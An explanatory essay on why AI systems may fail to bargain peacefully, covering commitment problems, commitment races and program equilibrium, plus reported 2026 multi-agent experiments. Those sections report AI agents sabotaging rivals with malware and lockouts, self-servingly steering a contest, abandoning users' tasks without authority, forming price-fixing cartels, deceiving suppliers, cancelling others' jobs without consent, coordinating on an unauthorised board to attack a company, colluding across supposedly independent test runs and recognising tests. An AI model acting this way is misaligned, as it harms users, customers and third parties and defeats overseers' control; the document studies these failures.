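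Suppose that the seller's limit (the lowest price they would accept) and the buyer's limit (the highest price they would pay) are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. In one of the best possible procedures, both sides name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A rational seller asks for two-thirds of their limit plus $25, and a rational buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus $8.33. A seller with a limit of $40 therefore asks for $51.67, while a buyer with a limit of $60 offers only $48.33. They fail to trade, although a deal would have gained them $20 in total. Under this procedure, trade happens only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. That excludes 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides, but these are the least valuable deals and account for only 16% of the possible gain.

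In the Yale market, where the price limits were also secret, o3 closed 98% of the possible deals as a buyer. This is compatible with the theorem, which describes parties that each exploit their secret for as much as they can gain. An agent whose opponents concede sooner can bargain hard and still close nearly every deal. Better reasoning would not prevent the failures the theorem predicts, because the proof already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. To avoid those failures, the parties would need to know more about each other or be able to prove more to each other.

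### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Even when neither side has secrets, a deal can fail because one side will later want to break it. Suppose A would win a fight today with probability 0.6, making a fight worth 50 units to A and 30 to B. Both know that A is about to become stronger, perhaps because its owner is installing a better model. From then on, A will win with probability 0.9, and a fight will cost each side only 5 units. Fighting will then be worth 85 units to A and 5 to B, and Nash's solution will give A 90 units and B 10.

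B can fight now and expect 30 units, or wait and receive 10. It prefers to fight, even though a lasting 60–40 split would be better for both. A would promise today to keep to 60–40, but once it is stronger, it can reopen the deal and get 90. B can foresee this, so the promise helps only if A can bind itself to it. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack.

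Compensating B in advance may not be enough. Suppose the cluster supplies 100 units a month for ten months, and A becomes stronger after the first month. A can immediately hand over at most the first month's entire supply. B would then get 10 units in each of the other nine months, for a total of 190. If B instead fights at the start for all 1,000 units, it has a 0.4 chance of winning and loses the equivalent of 100 units either way, so it expects 300. Fearon found that concessions of this kind fail when a side's expected decline is large compared with what it would lose by fighting. The rising side may do better to limit its own growth. Here, A's owner could postpone the new model or give B access to it.

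An advantage in striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B attacked first. A will then keep the peace only if it gets at least 65 units (0.75 × 100 − 10), and B only if it gets at least 45 (0.55 × 100 − 10). Together they need 110 units, but only 100 are at stake. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to an open fight on equal terms, but neither could trust the other not to attack. Fearon's general condition is that no peaceful split is stable when the gap between A's two probabilities of winning (here 0.30) exceeds the two sides' combined costs as a share of the stakes (here 0.20). He doubted that the advantage is often that large, or that it was in 1914. He thought it more commonly narrows the range of stable agreements and makes other problems, such as secrets, harder to overcome.

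Sometimes the disputed resource is a source of strength, as computing power is for AI systems. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because its leaders believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over sources of strength to the same mechanism, a large, rapid shift in power that the parties cannot credibly promise not to exploit. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* predicts commitment problems between people and AI systems too, partly because AI capabilities can change quickly.

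Powell also reinterpreted disputes over things that nobody can divide as commitment problems. Fearon had treated such disputes as a possible but less convincing third explanation. If A and B cannot split the cluster, they can hold a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6. A then expects 60 units and B 40, which is 10 more for each than they would expect from fighting. Clifton's 2020 research agenda suggests drawing the winner from a simulation of the conflict that both sides trust. But the loser gets nothing and could still start a real fight, so the lottery works only if both can commit to honouring the result.

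### Commitment races

The ability to make binding commitments would solve many of these problems but create another. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could get into a race to make commitments before one another. The argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in, and it will usually give in to a credible threat itself, even an unfair one. An agent that commits early can therefore control the behaviour of one that commits later. Each would benefit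 if both thought longer before committing, but each wants to commit first.

Suppose that A and B are now equally strong and that a fight would destroy the whole resource. Each can lock in a demand for 80 units without knowing what the other has done. The outcomes are as follows, with A's payoff first:

| | B locks in | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in** | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| **A holds back** | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

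If A expects B to lock in, A should hold back and take 20 units instead of nothing. If A expects B to hold back, A should lock in and take 80 instead of 50. There are thus two Nash equilibria in which exactly one side locks in, but the parties can't tell from the game which side it should be.

In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If B locks in with probability *r*, A expects 80(1 − *r*) from locking in and 20*r* + 50(1 − *r*) from holding back. These are equal when *r* = 0.6. Each side then locks in 60% of the time, so they clash 36% of the time and each expects 32 units. Each would get 50 if both held back, but neither can count on the other to do it.

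Letting the sides watch each other can help or hurt. If B sees A preparing to lock in, B can avoid a clash, but A also has more reason to lock in if B is watching. Clifton's 2020 agenda notes that in a game of chicken, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

People seldom ruin themselves over threats, but in *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo gives two reasons why AI systems might. People can rarely bind themselves completely, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code. Concern for reputation, which restrains people, might also be weaker in a system that does not expect to meet many powerful rivals. Kokotajlo said he held these claims weakly, though, and was not certain that the problem is a big one.

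An agent may also make locking in unprofitable by sometimes refusing unfair demands. Suppose A knows that B will refuse a demand for 80 units 40% of the time. Locking in is then worth only 48 units to A on average, less than the 50 it would get if both held back. B gives up something whenever it refuses, but if the policy deters such demands, B will rarely have to. This defence depends on A learning about B's policy before A commits, and on both agreeing that 50–50 is the fair split, since B has to know which demands to refuse.

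### Disagreement about what is fair

Commitments are also dangerous when the parties hold different ideas of fairness. In the original dispute with A's share capped at 60 units, Nash's rule gave a 60–40 split, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave roughly 57–43. If A has committed to taking no less than 60 and B to taking no less than 43, their demands add up to 103 units and they fight, which leaves A with 50 on average and B with 30. Each would have done better by accepting the other's terms, A by about 7 units and B by 10.

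Kokotajlo describes a similar clash between two systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can. Each alters itself to resist and punish bullies. One counts it as bullying to demand more than Nash's solution gives, while the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war, even though neither set out to exploit the other.

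Separate training could give AI systems different standards for a fair deal. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges draws an analogy with experiments in which one person proposes how to divide some money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Western university students offered 42–48% on average, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. People also tend to cooperate less with people from other cultures than with their own group, although Torges notes that distrust of strangers could explain this too. AI systems trained together learn to reach agreement with partners like themselves. Systems trained separately may each have learned a standard that works well with their training partners but fails with each other.

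### Whether greater intelligence would prevent these failures

Much more capable AI systems might have ways of avoiding conflict that states and people lack. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) gives reasons for both optimism and doubt about this. AI systems could deal with secrets by making copies of themselves and letting their counterparts inspect the copies. Research on programs that read each other's code develops this possibility further.

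In the example of the strong and the weak A, B would offer a strong A 71 units in return for proof of its strength, since B would then keep 29 instead of the 10 it expects from a fight. Once a strong A can prove its strength, B can treat an A that offers no proof as weak. If a secret would be dangerous to reveal, the copies could examine each other in isolation and send back only what the parties need for a bargain. Alternatively, A could reveal the flaw in B's software after B had committed not to use the information against A. Clifton reports a theoretical result that agents able to make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an equilibrium available that wastes nothing.

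Capable systems might also solve the problem of broken promises. Two of them could build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, while an expert lawyer or diplomat can offer a client nothing comparable. In the shifting-power example, A could hand its new strength to such a successor so that the 60–40 split would last.

Clifton thinks these abilities may not arrive in time. AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or examine how an opponent works. Even a system that could make itself more transparent might hesitate if doing so took long enough for a rival to gain a decisive lead. Very complex systems may also be hard to understand at any level of intelligence. If their willingness to fight depended on many factors, an opponent might be able to discover it only through resource-intensive simulations, and might still not know whether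 it had seen the real system.

Partial progress could make matters worse. Credible commitments help parties keep promises, but they also make threats more effective, so a greater ability to commit could lead to more threats and more losses when victims resist. Knowing more does not always bring peace either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of Hitler's aims. He also notes that 70 of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. By then the two sides had usually learned a good deal about each other's strength and determination, so secrets alone cannot explain why they kept fighting.

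Commitment races are even harder to eliminate by making the agents more capable. An agent may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to, however well it can prove its own commitments. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance on a second procedure to use if their first demands clash, but their demands might clash there too. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, took the opposite view about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. It originally argued that an agent can resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and revised the post to claim only that the proposed method would keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster.

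All of these arguments depend on the systems disliking conflict, and training might weaken that dislike. If developers select agents for beating their opponents rather than for their own total score, an agent can succeed by harming others even when this lowers its own score. A spiteful agent values the damage that a fight does to its opponent, which offsets part of its own loss. It therefore needs a better offer to settle, which shrinks the bargaining range.

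### Failures between aligned systems

An AI system could be free of spite, faithful to its principal and an excellent negotiator, and still fail to reach agreement. Torges compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe and would probably have preferred complete surrender, yet they came close to war. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been certain to avoid it.

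Capable bargainers can fail to agree because several ways of bargaining can be equally rational. Two loyal agents may follow different standards of fairness. They may also start with different beliefs about how often opponents bluff, so that one makes a threat it considers credible and the other dismisses it. Here Torges departs from Fearon's assumption that equally informed rational parties will agree on the odds. For AI systems, the starting beliefs could depend on accidents of training, such as a model's random initial values or the opponents it practises against. Later experience might not correct them, because an opponent's past behaviour often fits several explanations.

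Letting the systems discuss the merits of each standard before bargaining may not solve the problem. Any standard will favour one of them, so choosing one is another bargain that can fail in the same way. Torges accepts that reasonable systems might settle on a common standard by argument, and doubts only that training is sure to produce systems that reason like this. The case is theoretical and shows that failure is possible, but not how often it would happen.

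Torges thinks developers may be better placed to solve the problem now than their systems will be later. Developers do not yet know which standard would favour their own system, but they know a catastrophic conflict would hurt them all. They could coordinate on the training environments and rewards that shape how their systems bargain, or build a single system together. Agreement would be easiest if one developer were clearly ahead, since the others could adapt to its choices. In a close race, each developer might settle on its own approach before learning what the others had chosen.

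## Sabotage, price-fixing and shared mistakes in groups of agents

In 2026 experiments where failing to agree had bad consequences, AI agents often damaged each other's work before trying to negotiate. Much of the evidence comes from an August study in which Anthropic had groups of Claude agents work on shared servers, take part in simulated markets and make joint decisions. Other researchers have tested models from several companies. In two incidents during security tests, agents coordinated without permission.

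### Three agents on one server

Anthropic gave three copies of one model their own computers and access to a fourth computer, which ran a Python program. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The copies did not know about each other at first. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

Only one version could take over from the original, so an agent that installed its own version undid the work of the other two. With every model, the agents soon took this interference for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and wrote malicious software that copied itself. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

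- **Force:** one agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent give up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **No settlement:** the conflict is still going on after four hours.

Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the study, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

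In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene. But the 98% includes some runs in which one Mythos 5 agent won by force and then reversed what it had done.

The study, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired this experiment. A commentary on it, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), calls the set-up a stress test because the researchers deliberately gave the agents contradictory tasks and full administrative rights. Ordinary work seldom combines the two. The 98% figure is therefore some evidence of how such conflicts end, but it doesn't measure how often they start.

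### A contest that the users never agreed to

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict by agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and let the winner keep the program. As with the lottery over the computing cluster, this solution depended on the losers honouring the result, and they did.

The contest was less neutral than a lottery. In one run, the agent working in Rust noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win, and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for performance measures that the others would accept but that would still favour Rust. Torges had warned that choosing a standard is itself a bargain, and in this run one side chose the standard and the other two accepted it.

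The Go and TypeScript agents then abandoned the rewrites their users had asked for, though nobody had given them authority to do so. The commentary concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users lost out in a deal they had no part in. No single program could have satisfied all three users, so some disappointment was unavoidable. But the users might have preferred to keep the Python version or run separate copies, and they might have cared more about which language their staff could maintain than about speed.

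### Agreements at the customers' expense

Anthropic tested whether agents would collude against customers in a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition in which sellers offer identical goods. Three to eight agents took part, all paying the same wholesale price and each trying to maximise its own profit.

Suppose three sellers pay $10 for an item and 30 customers per round each buy one from the cheapest seller. If all three charge $15, they share the customers and earn $50 each. A seller that drops to $14.99 gets all 30 customers and earns almost $150. If the others then cut their prices too, the price soon falls close to $10 and nobody earns much. The seller that undercut gains about $100 once but loses about $50 in each round of the price war that follows, so two such rounds cancel the gain. Sellers who expect to meet again many times therefore have a reason to keep prices high,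 provided each believes the others will too.

When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents used the public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

 

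Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Equal prices are weaker evidence of collusion than a written agreement, because sellers with equal costs would also end up charging the same price if they competed hard. Under collusion, though, that price stays further above cost than it would under competition.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a longer simulation called Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, bargaining with them by email and setting prices. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that in a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with $3,200.

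A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes one of the bargains in that round. All three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. This took one cent off its 65-cent margin, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. The management acknowledged such reports but never stepped in.

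The cartel failed because nobody could enforce the promise, the same reason Fearon gave for broken peace agreements. Its failure helped customers, though only by a cent. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Any tool that makes agents' promises binding would help cartels as well as honest traders.

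Newer models have not consistently colluded more or less than older ones. Futurism reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels and earned less. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion among those three models in four Arena games, though all three deceived their suppliers.

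Training accounts for some of these swings. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic traced the lies and cartels of earlier Claude models to two kinds of training, one for business tasks and one for resisting hostile agents. Training an agent to resist exploitation may therefore lead it to exploit others. Anderson says the behaviour disappeared once Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, although Andon Labs still found some cartels.

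### Why copies make the same choices

Selling agents that run on the same model may settle on the same price without communicating. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, the text it receives and the software around it. Copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to favour the same option when their instructions and software also match. Models pick their words with some randomness, but this seldom overturns a strong preference.

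In an early version of one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to create something impressive, more than half chose to build either a program that draws images by simulating light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

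Correlated choices matter most when the choice is a mistake. Suppose ten agents each have a 5% chance of misjudging a situation. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong together about once in ten trillion cases. If they always err together, it will happen once in twenty. The average number of errors is the same, but a company that relies on nine agents to catch the tenth's mistake is safe only if the errors are independent. Real copies of an agent fall somewhere between these two extremes.

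In one Anthropic experiment, agents managed jobs for a system that could accept only a limited number of them. The agents had no way to coordinate, and each could improve its own chances of being accepted by asking more often, so they soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

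Similarity is useful when agents need to match each other, as in the study by Hammond and colleagues, where two models had to pull over to the same side of the road. It is harmful when agents need to take turns or spread out. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own agents did, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

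### Coordination without permission

Anderson sees the same danger in two incidents from 2026. In one, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026), two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately estimated that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 were involved in the attack. In the other incident, the UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across test runs that were supposed to be independent.

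Anderson infers that when one copy starts to misbehave in a particular situation, others are likely to follow, even if none of them has a lasting harmful goal. The evidence that misbehavior spreads this way is not clear-cut, because the OpenAI agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The group may have encouraged them without changing their aims. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking tasks, so the tests are a poor guide to how its products behave. But nobody had instructed the agents to work together, and the attack hit a real company.

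### Facts that stay with one agent

Even copies of one model can hold different information, and then a good decision depends on pooling it. Suppose four agents must hire one of two candidates. All four know the same three strengths of the first candidate. Each also knows one strength of the second that the others don't, for a total of four. If the agents discuss only what they all know, they will choose the wrong person.

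Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions of this kind about hiring, investment and property, with 400 runs for each model. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, and groups of other models in 17–36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Human groups are prone to the same failure, because people keep quiet about what only they know or drop it once a consensus has formed.

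Trusting other agents more would not be a general solution, because a negotiator also has to detect lies. In another experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions between them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

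### One agent each, or one for everyone

A group of agents can do badly even without rivalry or lies. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied everyday requests that compete for something limited but leave room for compromise. It compared a team, in which each user has a separate agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. The study used 77 scenarios across four settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

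In one scenario, four researchers' agents share an overnight allowance of 100 million tokens, the units of text in which providers measure use of an AI model, but their jobs need 288 million. The agents have to drop the less important jobs, but each initially knows only its own user's needs. The table shows average results for teams whose agents could message one another. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The third gives the share of urgent patients for whom the agents both booked a slot in time and rebooked the patient they displaced.

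| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI allowance | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed group food orders or booked trips, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

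With the shared allowance, many agents never acted at all. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did, or fewer than two agents per team on average. OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen instead overstepped, cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this in about half of its runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a company that tracked only total output might reward it.

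Communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams booked more patients when their agents could not message each other and relied on shared notes. In 80% of the cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls and the Opus 5 team missed the deadline, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, but the team did not act on them. In the group orders, agents sent almost every special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before receiving it.

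In the group-order setting, agents also made unfounded claims about people in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. A Claude model judged which claims were unfounded, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones. Still, the finding is consistent with Project Deal, in which an agent invented a house move.

Separate agents can also do better than a coordinator. With stricter booking instructions, the clinic teams overtook the coordinator, reaching 95% for Opus 5. A coordinator is also not always an option. Colleagues or housemates might accept a single agent, but a buyer and a seller would have to trust it with their price limits. A user with urgent work might also prefer an agent that puts that work first, even if the group gets less done.

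### Whether stronger models behave better

Mythos 5, the strongest model, did best by a wide margin on several of Anthropic's tests. It reached the most truces, pooled facts far better than the others and was the hardest to mislead. If these abilities keep improving, newer agents should have fewer conflicts caused by misunderstandings.

But better results do not always come from better cooperation. When Anthropic had 80 agents build a game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, respectively, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high acceptance rate. Agents that avoid each other do well when they can divide the work, but the three agents on one server could not divide theirs.

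A common goal can also make a group less scrupulous. In a separate study of simulated consultancies and software teams, Anthropic found that groups of agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

The same model can behave very differently in two settings. Opus 5 never cancelled another user's job in the experiments of Paliskara and colleagues, where it had a user's work to finish, but it broke more truces than its rivals in the Arena, where it had competitors to beat. A developer who had tested it only on shared office work would not have predicted how it behaved in a market. Capability alone explains little here, especially since new models also differ in their training.

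Models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2, the single-player version, and recalled details from the paper about it, according to a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions, and it placed only small orders. A model that recognises a simulation may look more careful, or less competent, than it would be with real money.

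Stronger models act faster, which matters whether or not they act well. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before looking for a settlement, and warned that more capable models can resort to force sooner. Most of the Mythos models' conflicts ended within two hours, so a person who checked the server at the end of the working day would have found one version installed, two projects abandoned, and a polite note from the losing agents.

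## Agreements between programs that can read each other

Players in the prisoner's dilemma cannot rely on each other's promises to cooperate, but computer programs might solve this problem by reading each other's code before they act. Suppose A and B each submit a program that receives the other program's code as input and then cooperates or defects on the player's behalf. A Nash equilibrium of this game, in which players choose programs instead of moves, is called a program equilibrium, a term the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

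As before, A and B get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. They meet only once, so neither can punish the other later.

### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's example was a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit this program, each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither gains by switching, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

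These programs cooperate only if their source code matches exactly. If one player adds a comment to the code, or writes the program in Python while the other uses C++, both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know all of them in advance.

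Looser checks of an opponent's code are easy to fool. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

A better test would depend on what the opponent's program does, not on how it is written. Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it.

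Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this result is harder to see. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch writes that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try this question without hints, and that all of them, including him, got it wrong at first.

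The reason is a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Each program will then find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates. So if P has a proof, P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the two programs' code. They therefore amount to a proof of the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true".
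4. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. P therefore has a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

This reasoning would fail at step 3 for most statements, because a system of proof cannot generally establish its own reliability. It works here because the programs act on the proof and so make its conclusion true.

Self-fulfilling reasoning can also lead to mutual defection. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates otherwise. Two copies of it defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot.

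*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot. The programs are mirror images, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof that one could use into a proof of the same length for the other. Their proof searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its opponent cooperates when the opponent actually defected, which is impossible. So both searches fail, and each program falls back on its default. FairBot defects and gets 3, while the other program cooperates and gets 0.

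A computer could not run the original FairBot, because its search for a proof might never end. Critch replaced it with a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed number of characters, and proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if one searches further than the other or their code differs. If the limits are too small for either to complete a proof, both defect.

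A limit makes the search finite, but it is still far too long to run. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what their programs would do instead of running them. Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked proofs. AI systems can thus already prove how small programs will behave toward each other, at least when researchers set up the problem.

### Cooperating with a small probability

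A program could also run its opponent's code to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever reaches a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple solution, a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

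When two of these programs meet, A's program may simulate B's, which may simulate A's again, and so on. At each level, the program has a chance ε of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain is certain to end eventually. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the one it simulated, so the two real programs always cooperate, however small ε is.

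If A submits a program that always defects instead, B's program cooperates with probability ε, which gives A a payoff of 3. With probability 1 − ε it simulates A's program, copies the defection, and leaves A with 1. On average A gets:

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

When ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 that A would get by cooperating. If ε is 0.1, for example, a defector gets 1.2. Defecting only some of the time does not help either, because a program that cooperates with probability *p* gets 1 + 2ε + *p*(1 − 2ε), which is highest when *p* is 1.

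A smaller ε makes defection less profitable but requires more computation. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01. Oesterheld told Filan that software could often recognise the repetition and skip most of it.

Programs that use different methods can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot and the ε program do so. The ε program always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with it, and Löb's theorem then gives FairBot the proof it needs that the ε program will cooperate. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against both.

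FairBot and the ε program cooperate even with an opponent that would cooperate no matter what, so they get 2 when they could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed a stricter program that cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It defects against unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

The ε program may also never finish running when there are three or more players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below one half, so the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solved this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. They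 also showed that without shared random numbers, programs that only simulate each other cannot reach every agreement that programs comparing code can.

### Many stable agreements, including bad ones

Program equilibrium allows mutual cooperation, but it also allows many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that any outcome the players could produce can be a program equilibrium if it gives each of them at least what they could secure when all the others try to keep their payoff down. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Each player submits a program that plays its part in the chosen outcome if the others have submitted the matching programs, and otherwise punishes whoever has not.

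In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Suppose A's program always cooperates while B's cooperates only 60% of the time. A gets 1.2 on average and B gets 2.4. This is an equilibrium if B's program always defects when A submits anything else, because A would then get at most 1.

The same thing happens in the dispute over computing time, where a fight is worth 50 units to A and 30 to B. For any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units, the two programs could each accept that split and fight if the other program does not match. Every split in the bargaining range is then an equilibrium. But if A submits a program that accepts no less than 68 units and B submits one that accepts no less than 45, they fight. A and B have to settle on a split before they write their programs, which is the bargaining problem they started with. Each also has a reason to publish its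 program first, which could set off a commitment race.

Some of the equilibria are worse for a player than anything in the original bargaining range. Suppose that B could also attack A's other systems, leaving A with 10 units whatever A did. B's program could offer A 15 units and launch the attack if A's program did not accept. A would do better to accept the 15 than to be left with 10, even though an ordinary fight would have been worth 50. Because A would accept, B would never have to launch the attack. Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists often regard the folk theorem as good news, but that he has very mixed feelings about it because "a lot of really bad outcomes can happen".

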